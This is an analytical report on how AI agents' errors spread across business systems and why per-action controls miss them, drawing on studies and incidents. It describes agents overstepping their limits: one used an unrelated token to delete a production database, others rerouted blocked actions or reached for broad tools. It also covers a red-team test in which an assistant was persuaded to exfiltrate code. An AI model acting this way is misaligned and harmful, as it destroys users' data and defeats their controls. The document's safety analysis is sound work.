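In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan often changed the next action but kept the belief behind it.

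These last results partly reflect the sample, which includes only failed runs. When an agent notices and corrects its error, the run often succeeds, so it is excluded. The figures describe how agents fail, but they don't measure how often agents catch their mistakes.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model with invented probabilities to show how much error correction matters. An error enters at 3% of steps, and once present it has a 5% chance at each step of causing an irreversible failure. An agent that never corrects its errors has about a 10% chance of completing 100 steps without such a failure. A 25% chance of correcting an error at each step raises this to about 60%.

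For each real run, Claude also judged which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it. Several controls could apply to the same run. The last column shows how the controls apply to the invented bottle order.

| Control | Runs reached, of 95 | Use in the bottle example |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 70 | Compares the confirmation with the shop's need for 480 bottles |
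| A task contract that fixes the goal and limits at the start | 64 | States "480 bottles, at most $3,000" |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 41 | Reads the supplier's current form |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 36 | Shows that the note is months old |
| Review by a person | 31 | Asks the owner to confirm 480 cases |

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have resumed with the same fault.

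This evidence is useful for deciding where to look for errors, but weaker on which controls work, because nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. Nobody checked Claude's labels either, although people had separately marked a decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs from the larger collection. In 52 of those runs, the point where Claude placed the start of the error was within one step of that mistake. The most serious gap for commerce is that the tasks were mostly questions and programming exercises in closed environments. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared system or one belonging to another company. The results therefore apply mainly to false beliefs and outputs accepted as valid, and provide almost no evidence about commitments.

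### Ordinary business software passes errors along too

Errors passed from one system to another before AI agents existed. If a clerk types 480 by mistake into conventional purchasing software, the software may send the order to the supplier and the invoice to the accounts system, which pays the deposit. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) gives examples from other industries, such as a software update that crashes a railway's monitoring system and delays maintenance.

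Ordinary software follows paths that people set in advance, while an agent chooses its path as it runs. In *SoK*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as assembling its own program from natural-language instructions. Ordinary purchasing software sends certain fields to the accounts system because a programmer connected the two. It won't respond to a full stockroom by drafting a storage contract unless someone has built that function. Some retailers use software that marks down excess stock automatically, but they can find the rule in the code and test it with 480 cases in stock before they switch it on.

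Shi and colleagues also try to prove the difference mathematically. They show that no method can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the result that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. But the same limit applies to ordinary programs, so it doesn't set agents apart. The result also concerns only prediction. A database that rejects every request to delete a record prevents deletion through that interface, even if nobody can predict what the agent will request.

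The practical difference is real but limited. People don't always know what paths a system can take, even when those paths are fixed. Knight's old code had been on its servers for years, and nobody there foresaw what the reused flag would do. Many products sold as agents may also be closer to ordinary software. A system that always performs the same three steps lacks the loop that Reid and colleagues require of an agent. Even a true agent has few paths to choose from if it can act in only one system.

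The owner of the bottle shop also chooses her own steps and has access to everything the agent does, so she could have made the same mistakes in the same order. In a larger company, though, the buyer would have to ask a lawyer to review the storage contract and an engineer to change the prices, and either might ask why there are so many bottles. When one agent does all three jobs, those conversations don't happen. Some of the agent's mistakes may also take a long time to appear. Reid and colleagues note that software errors surface quickly because a program can test the result, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to check it.

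A company can work out beforehand which systems an agent's error could reach if it knows all the agent's permissions and any credentials the agent might find. It can't list the exact paths the error could take, as it could for ordinary software, because the agent may respond to a full stockroom by signing a storage contract one time and cutting prices another.

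## Why does a limit on one kind of action miss the harm?

Suppose the owner of the bottle shop had capped each of her agent's payments at $15,000. This cap is a single-action control, a check on only one kind of action. Such a control is enough if every way of causing harm requires that action and the quantity being checked sets an upper limit on the harm.

One formula covers both requirements. Let H be the harm done by a whole sequence of actions, and let q₁ to qₙ be the amounts measured each time the controlled action occurs. The condition is that some fixed number k satisfies the following for every sequence the agent could carry out:

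H ≤ k × (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

Suppose the harm from a sequence of actions is at most k times the total size of its controlled actions. A sequence with no controlled actions must then do no harm, and a limit Q on the total keeps the harm to at most k × Q. A limit c on each controlled action is weaker, because n of them can do harm of up to k × n × c, which has no upper bound unless the firm also limits n.

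### How closely trading fits

An algorithm's trading losses come from its orders, and every order should pass through a gateway. A firm that buys 500 shares at 20 euros can lose at most the 10,000 euros it paid, because a share price can't fall below zero. For purchases, k is therefore 1, so limiting their total value also limits the loss. The US Market Access Rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls that "systematically limit the financial exposure" of the broker.

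The fit is only rough. A firm that sells borrowed shares must later buy them back, and that price has no upper limit. Large orders can also harm other investors by moving prices. Some firms also don't control their totals properly. *Market Access Rule* (2026), from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, criticises firms that rely too much on separate controls and fail to consider them together.

General commerce doesn't come close to meeting the condition. An agent can accept a contract by email without paying anything, so H can be large while the sum of payments is zero. Even when the agent does pay, the amount may be a poor guide to the harm, because a $1,000 rent payment could be the first of three or the first of sixty.

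### The bottle order under a $15,000 cap

The agent's mistaken order for 480 cases led it to pay a deposit, rent storage and cut every price in the web shop by 20%. Suppose the shop normally sells $30,000 of goods a week. If customers buy the same goods as before, the price cut reduces weekly sales to $24,000.

| Item | Amount | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | $14,400 | Passes |
| First month's rent | $1,000 | Passes |
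| Both payments together | $15,400 | None, because the cap applies to each payment separately |
| Order and storage contract | $60,600 | None, because signing is not a payment |
| Revenue forgone through the price cut | $6,000 a week | None, because editing code is not a payment |

After eleven weeks, the shop would have forgone $66,000 in revenue, more than the $60,600 value of both contracts. But the contracts provide bottles and storage, and the shop would have spent $2,400 on bottles anyway. The forgone revenue brings it nothing unless the lower prices attract more customers.

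The cap would stop the agent from paying the remaining $43,200 for the bottles in one go, but the shop would still owe the money. The agent could also pay in three instalments of $14,400, each of which the cap would allow.

A $15,000 cap on total payments would have blocked the rent but not the deposit, and it would have left both contracts in force. A $3,000 cap on each order would have worked much better because it would have stopped the mistake at the first step. But the owner would have had to choose that control beforehand, and it would not prevent an error that began in the pricing code.

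### A kind of action nobody limited

The price cut is the simplest case. It costs the shop $6,000 a week in revenue but involves no payment, so no cap on payments could stop it.

An agent can also start a process that has broader permissions than its own. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs in a restricted environment but can trigger the company's pipeline, the automated process that tests and releases software. The pipeline may hold the credentials for the live systems and isn't bound by the agent's restrictions, so the agent may be able to change a live service that it couldn't reach directly.

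Limiting only the obviously dangerous actions leaves many others open. In the benchmark *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their permissions in 19.2% of tasks. They did so at similar rates in both versions of 91 paired tasks, which differed in whether the unauthorised action caused direct harm to safety or privacy. Some agents exceeded their permissions without completing the task, so a failed task doesn't show that the agent stayed within them.

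### One kind of action in place of another

An agent that is limited in one kind of action can still reach the same result through another. In Project Vend, an experiment in which an AI agent ran a small shop, refunds replaced discounts. A $20 refund costs a shop as much as a $20 discount, but a limit on discounts doesn't cover refunds.

The bottle shop's agent could make a similar switch. If the cap blocked a payment, the agent might ask the supplier for credit, which requires only an email. The shop would then owe the same amount, perhaps with interest. The agent could do this without intending to evade the cap, because the payment failed and it has other tools for pursuing its goal.

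Agents sometimes choose a more powerful tool even when nothing has blocked the narrower one. Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 a task that needed only tools for reading and writing files, but also gave it a shell, which can run almost any command on the computer. In 4 of 10 runs, the agent went beyond the task's intended scope. After Goel restricted the list of permitted tools, the agent stayed within scope in all 10 runs but completed 6 tasks instead of 7.

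In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) suggest that agents tend to choose broad tools because they are easier to call. A narrow tool often requires the agent to specify a folder or an account, while a broad tool needs less detail. Li and Zhao draw on earlier tests in which models seldom declined to choose a tool and, when they chose wrongly, tended to pick one with more authority.

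### Permitted steps that combine into harm

In the bottle example, each of the two payments is within the limit, but their total exceeds it. Other harmful combinations have no total to compare with a limit. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends web requests. Each tool passes its own security checks, but an agent with both can read an internal document and send it to an outside server.

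Neither reading a document nor sending a web request does damage on its own. The harm depends on what the agent read before it sent the request. In general, testing each action separately does not limit a harm that depends on the whole sequence.

Several experiments have produced such combinations. In Goel's test, the agent ran pipeline scripts that leaked secrets in all 10 runs. With a policy check in place, it leaked none and still completed every task. Ten runs of one prepared scenario show that the failure can happen and that a check can prevent it, but they don't show how common the failure is.

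Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested skills, which are reusable packages that tell an agent how to do a job. They paired skills that could only find information with skills that could act on it. The rate of harmful outcomes was close to zero when agents used the skills separately but reached 33.6% when agents combined them. In another test, an earlier skill supplied only advice or findings, such as a remark that a request "appears documented". Agents often treated this as approval, and the share of risky requests they approved rose from 15.7% to 27.0%.

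Payments can form harmful patterns too. For *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), Srivastava and Paul of Gordon AI simulated agents' purchases using data from real services and payments. Their detectors could use an agent's payment history as well as the current request. The detectors flagged 89% of the cases in which payments gradually rose, but only 53% of those in which the agent split a payment to stay under a limit, and none of those in which payments rotated among different payees. With about 30 cases of each kind, these percentages are imprecise, but they suggest that a detector with a record of the whole sequence must also be set up to look for the specific pattern.

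A check on the running total can work well when the harm depends on a total. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested an agent that shared calendar information. In over a third of runs with one model, the agent's disclosures were each permitted but together revealed more than the user had agreed to share. A check on the total prevented this, and a second model never overshared. Pandey and colleagues also prove that some harms cannot be identified from a single sequence of actions without false alarms. For example, an assistant might offer one meeting time if a busy slot is a confidential interview and another if it is not. Either offer looks normal, and the leak shows only when someone compares the two cases.

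### A check without the context

Some actions are wrong because of facts outside the data being checked. A payment check would pass the bottle deposit because nothing in the payment shows that the shop actually needs 480 bottles.

An agent can also use a valid permission to cause harm. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Li and Zhao argue more generally that the harm of an action lies in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority the user granted. A command to delete user 7731 has the same text whether or not the owner asked for the deletion, so a check needs a separate record of what the owner allowed.

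Owners can supply some of this context by setting a task's goal and limits at the start, but Li and Zhao list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. For example, the instruction "keep the shop stocked" leaves unclear whether the agent may rent storage.

Even with context, overcharging can also be hard to distinguish from an honest price change. Srivastava and Paul simulated genuine sellers that charged 15% to 70% more than their quoted price. The detectors flagged 3% of these cases and 6.5% of harmless sessions. About one in seven honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quote. To catch more of the overcharging, the detectors would have had to refuse about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

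### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew of a version of this problem long before AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a slightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into a form a computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information.

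The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the records.

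The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that had installed it, so in Hardy's words it "serves two masters". It needed the company's authority to save statistics and should have used only the user's authority to save debugging information, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. It was a confused deputy because it acted with others' authority without distinguishing whose authority applied.

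Hardy considers several extra checks and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't refuse all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to save their output there. It couldn't refuse all files in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to them. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. At Tymshare, each new permission opened security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

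Tymshare then let programs state which of their two authorities they were using. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the method didn't extend easily to permissions for things other than files. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user without permission to write to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it.

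An agent can be a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose a supplier emails the bottle shop's agent and asks for the shop's customer list, saying it needs the list to plan deliveries. The supplier has no access to the list, but the agent does because it runs under the owner's account. If the agent sends the list, the database and the mail server both receive a valid request from the owner's account. The healthcare agent that let a colleague obtain patients' records had the same fault.

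Capabilities would help with such requests, but they are harder to use with an agent than with a compiler. A programmer can write code that always uses the user's capability for debugging files. An agent's model chooses which tool to use each time, and the supplier's email is part of the text it bases that choice on. An agent that holds capabilities for both the customer list and the mail server can still combine them. Capabilities also wouldn't have prevented the mistaken bottle order, because the owner had authorised her agent to buy bottles and the error was in the quantity.

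### Why one overall limit is hard to build

The owner could try to limit the agent's total exposure across all its actions, as a trading firm does with its orders. She would need a common unit for adding up the actions and a shared ledger, a running record that the control can check before each new action.

Some contract duties have a set price, as in the storage contract, but a promise to deliver by Friday or to buy from only one supplier may not. Lost data may cost almost nothing if the shop has a backup and a great deal if it doesn't. The cost of a legal breach depends on whether a regulator or court acts and what it decides. The owner could put a dollar figure on each, but the total would mix known prices with guesses.

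The records are also in different places. The bank has the payments, the supplier has the order, the storage contract is in an inbox, and the prices are in the web shop's code. Srivastava and Paul identify five levels at which evidence about an agent's payment can appear: the agent's reasoning, the payment request, the settlement system, the seller, and the person or organisation the agent acts for. No single party observes all five. Even a unit and a ledger are not enough. Knight had both but had not connected the ledger to anything that could stop an order.

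### Can rough prices solve the problem?

Businesses and insurers routinely price uncertain losses, so they could also price an agent's actions. The prices needn't be exact, because a limit that stops most large losses would still be useful.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) develops this idea into a system where the agent can only propose actions, and separate software estimates how much each could cost compared with a safe alternative. The software then sets that amount aside from a fixed reserve. If too little remains, it carries out the safe alternative, such as saving a draft for a person to approve. Five small refunds that add up to one large one draw on the same reserve, as do the parts of a split purchase order, so the agent gains nothing by splitting them. In a live database test with three models, the system prevented losses from all three when the reserve was small.

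This works well for split payments and some substitutions, but less well for commitments. Chen concedes that cancelling an obligation to another party without its consent "cannot be priced at any budget", and the safe alternative is to hand such actions to a person. The bottle order and the storage contract are both in this class, as a correct order for 20 cases would be. The scheme would therefore rely on the owner's judgement, rather than a price, for the mistakes that cost the shop most.

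Human review is reasonable for an order worth $57,600 but not for every small purchase. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, and they put the cost of one human review at about a dollar, 143 times as much.

Prices also don't transfer easily between domains. Chen compared four settings, including database changes, customer refunds and airline bookings. The system required a reserve before it would allow half of the agents' authority, and the size of that reserve varied 22-fold across the settings. An owner who sets one budget for an agent that does all these jobs would need to know how the risks compare.

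*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately an insurer could price an agent's losses. In simulated data, a price based only on which product the customer used was wrong by $17,700 on average. Adding information about the customer, the task and the agent's actions reduced the average error to $569. In 1,000 real coding runs, using the same information to decide when to intervene cut the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

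The dollar amounts are less certain than these results suggest. Xu and colleagues calculated the losses with their own rules, using public incidents to set the scale, because no records of settled insurance claims for agents were available. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 loss labels, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the size of the losses. The error is low partly because the prices and the simulated losses were based on much of the same information.

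Their method also requires a defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of similar work. Xu and colleagues say it can't price open-ended agents, whose possible actions and losses have no comparable history. An agent that only reorders bottles from one supplier could qualify, because its past orders show what a normal order costs. Once the agent can also sign storage contracts and rewrite the pricing code, those orders no longer show what a mistake could cost.

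## What happened when agents' errors spread in live systems?

### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that holds customers' data. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. The deletion then happened in five steps:

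1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details didn't work.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the cloud company that hosts PocketOS.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
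5. The volume held the production database and its backups, so PocketOS lost access to both.

The deletion took nine seconds. It involved two of the ways errors spread: the agent tried to make a repair with another kind of action, and its token worked in several systems.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked every reservation and sign-up made since. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still charging PocketOS's newest customers, even though they had no account in the restored database. A mistake in a software test had disrupted bookings and payments at companies that had nothing to do with the test.

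Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday 26 April. Both men told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact, so most of the outage was waiting time (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

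The agent's request had also made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable, but Railway had copies of the data all along. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer.

Sources differ on whether the deletion happened on 24 or 25 April. Crane published his post on 25 April and wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. The 25 April date probably comes from the date of the post.

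### The dispute over the cause

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and considered Railway's failures arguably worse.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Crane had given it explicit safety rules. When he asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Because the model generated this explanation afterward, it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The request itself, which Crane and Railway both published, is much stronger evidence.

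One of the rules the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. The agent had deleted the volume with a web request, so the rule, read literally, wouldn't have covered the deletion. Crane concludes that written instructions can't be the only safeguard, and his case supports this.

The two companies disagree about how narrowly Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that a project token can cover just one environment. He admits that this token covered the whole account because the creation process didn't make the choice obvious. But he mentions permissions for particular actions only when describing OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps. So Crane seems right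 that he couldn't have created an ordinary token just for managing domains.

Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and argues that a copy kept in the same place as the original is not a real backup.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) objects that calling an agent "rogue" doesn't explain how it got the power to do harm. That seems right here, because the agent chose to send the request, but the request succeeded because of the token and the API's lack of a delay. The location of the backups and Railway's slow response turned the mistake into a long outage. PocketOS also contributed by leaving the token where the agent could read it and keeping no recent copy of its data elsewhere. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

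### What would a narrower token have prevented?

A narrower token would have helped Crane only if it could not delete the production volume. Custom domains are usually the public addresses of live services, so his token probably needed access to production. A token limited to the production environment could still have deleted the volume.

| Safeguard | Would the deletion have succeeded? | Likely result |
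|---|---|---|
| Token for staging only | No, if the volume belonged only to production | No loss, but the token couldn't manage live domains |
| Token for production only | Yes | The same loss |
| Token for domain changes only | No | No loss of data, though the agent could still remove a domain |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Yes, but PocketOS could undo it | A short outage |
| Backups on separate storage | Yes | An outage and the loss of any changes since the last backup |

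A refusal would have blocked this request, but the agent might then have tried another way, as some agents did in Kaya and colleagues' database experiment. A token limited to domain changes would have protected PocketOS only if the agent could not find a more powerful one.

Railway chose the delay, so users now have 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the API, as they already did for one made in the dashboard. It also delays the deletion of backups. In a support thread called *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway says it is separating backups from volumes too. The delay is probably the most useful change because it works regardless of which token the agent finds or why it deletes the volume.

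But the delay doesn't cover every way of destroying data. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data through a command run inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. Railway answered that the two cases were very different because the agent at PocketOS had deleted a whole volume.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent that finds a stored token could still call the API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did, so his claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

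### The Kiro outage, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a similar dispute over an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system used by customers. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption.

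The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports, citing the Financial Times, that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. AWS normally required a second person to approve changes, but the engineers didn't need that approval in this case.

Amazon blamed the outage on "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

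These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both describe an agent working with an engineer's broad permissions, and Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which adds the second approval that the Financial Times found missing.

The misconfigured role and the agent's choice both contributed to the outage. The role made the deletion possible, and Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the outage too. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the system might have looked for a less drastic repair.

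The companies' interests also affect how they describe such events. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the role, just as Railway had a reason to blame the customer's agent.

The Kiro outage stayed almost entirely within one domain. A software error interrupted a software service, and customers couldn't track their costs for some hours, but neither side reports any effect on customers' spending.

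### Lost orders at Amazon's shop, March 2026

In March 2026, software errors cost Amazon sales. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see their account information or product prices for six hours.

According to Amazon, AI tools played a part in only one of the incidents it reviewed. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that its systems let the engineer's error affect more than it should have.

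According to Business Insider, as quoted in *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders on 2 March, when shoppers saw incorrect delivery times as they added items to their carts. An internal review listed Amazon's AI tool Q among the main contributors. Amazon admits that an AI tool was involved in one incident, but it is unclear whether it was this one.

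If Amazon's description is accurate, the tool made no changes itself. It gave advice based on an outdated page, much as the bottle shop's agent relied on an old note about the order form, and a person then acted on that advice in a live system, so removing the tool's permission to make changes would not have prevented the failure.

### An accounting agent's $50,000 bill

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case that began in accounting, based on a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A global financial-services provider used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger, and the agent could read and change the company's billing databases.

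The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. It then kept trying to correct the record, using paid services each time. In less than an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

This was a cross-domain failure because a bad ledger entry led to a large cloud bill and interfered with other transactions. A cap on the agent's payments would probably not have limited the bill, because the charges came from using a service, not from payments the agent sent. Each call cost about $3.30, low enough to pass most per-action limits.

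A limit on speed might not have helped either, because the agent made only a little over four calls per second. A limit on total calls, like the execution throttle in the EU's trading rules, would have worked better. With a limit of 100 calls, the agent would have spent about $330.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for PocketOS. The company is anonymous and has published no account of its own, so outsiders can't check what happened or how serious the disruption was.

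### Why most known cases began in software

The best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 began in software, and some stayed within it. In one, reported by Fortune (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent erased the site's network, services and database, including years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

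Software incidents could fill the public record even if agents were just as prone to error when buying goods, sending payments or agreeing contracts, for any of three reasons. Reid and colleagues found that firms commonly give coding agents more freedom than agents that deal with customers. Agents also still make few purchases, and mistakes in contracts tend to surface later than mistakes in software.

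The known cases show that a software error can harm a business in other domains. PocketOS's customers had trouble with bookings and billing, and Amazon lost orders. These cases are weaker evidence that a mistaken purchase can lead an agent to change code, as in the bottle example.

### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports can't show how often agents fail. Suppose agents carry out n tasks in live systems, a task has a probability p of causing a harmful incident, and a share r of those incidents becomes public. The expected number of public incidents, R, is then:

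R = n × p × r

The public sees only R, the number of incidents made public, which isn't enough to work out p, the rate of incidents per task. Suppose R is 20. If agents performed 10 million tasks and half of all incidents were made public, p is 4 in a million. But the same 20 could come from 1 million tasks with only 1% of incidents made public, and then p is 2 in a thousand, or 500 times as high.

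The same gap prevents a comparison with people. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check this, an outsider would need the number of comparable changes made with and without AI, and the number of failures in each group.

Near misses are also mostly absent from public reports. If Railway's API had already delayed deletions by 48 hours, Crane could have undone the deletion and might never have written about it. Public incidents therefore come disproportionately from systems where a safeguard was missing or failed. They can help a company find gaps in its own controls, but they don't show how often tokens with narrow permissions, delays or approval steps stop an error.

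Security tests find some weaknesses before they cause an accident, though the public rarely hears about these findings. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal assistant to copy confidential code to a GitHub account they controlled. The assistant had permission to use GitHub, so the transfer went to an approved destination. Mandiant published the result without naming the company.

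Many companies have good reasons to keep failures private. PocketOS's case became famous because its founder, angry with his suppliers, wrote a post that attracted more than 6.8 million views. The Kiro outage became news two months after it happened, when people with knowledge of it spoke to a newspaper. Roytburg also cites a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted this reference before the meeting to discuss them.

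A public record may preserve an early version of events. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, dated 27 April. The entry lists the loss of all backups and "significant data loss", although Crane had announced the day before that PocketOS had its data back.

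## What have experiments with agents in business shown?

Researchers can record everything an agent does in an experiment, including mistakes that someone catches in time, so experiments fill some of the gaps in incident reports. In several experiments, agents have traded for their owners or run a whole business, sometimes with real money. The range of actions open to these agents varied greatly, and the experiments with the widest range are the most useful for studying how errors spread.

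### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on the second phase of an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop for the company's staff. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money over time and sold tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded from San Francisco to New York and London.

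Claudius also got better tools, including a database of customers and orders, an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic deliberately left out a payment interface, so Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything. This check applied to a single action, purchasing, and did not cover what Claudius offered or promised in its messages to staff.

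Two more agents joined the business. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting sales targets for Claudius and deciding on its requests to treat customers leniently.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour Cash arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits. A refund or credit costs the shop an item's whole price, while a discount costs it only part. This is the clearest business example of an agent replacing one kind of action with another.

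The percentages don't show whether the shop gave away less money overall. Suppose it had been granting 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 each month, at a total cost of $300. After the change, 20 discounts and 30 refunds would cost $340. If it had started with only 5 refunds, the cost would have fallen from $250 to $190. The shop was also growing, so some of the extra refunds may have come from higher sales.

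Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive, was a lenient supervisor. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Seymour Cash. Requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product helped more, and led to higher prices and more realistic delivery dates.

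### Three failures that involved no purchase

An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier, then settle the difference between the supplier's price and the fixed price with the shop. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and at $0.50 the engineer would owe the shop $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts in the United States.

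In a separate incident, an employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become the shop's security officer and began negotiating a wage of $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and wrote that the chief executive would have to approve it anyway.

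The last failure began with a vote on a name for the chief executive agent. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for it. The colleague then proposed "Big Mihir" instead. Claudius confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people running the experiment had to give the role back to Seymour Cash.

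None of these three failures required the shop to buy anything, so the purchase check never applied, and even a purchase limit of zero would not have stopped them. The chief executive agent didn't make up for the missing check, since it had drafted the onion contract itself. People noticed the problems and intervened.

Only two of the three cases resemble cross-domain failures. In one, a problem with missing stock led to a job offer, and in the other, a mistake about a vote nearly gave a customer authority over the shop's finances. The onion contract began as a contract error, and its harm would have come from the contract itself. It shows that a purchase check can miss an illegal agreement, but not that an error spread from one domain to another.

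### The Wall Street Journal trial

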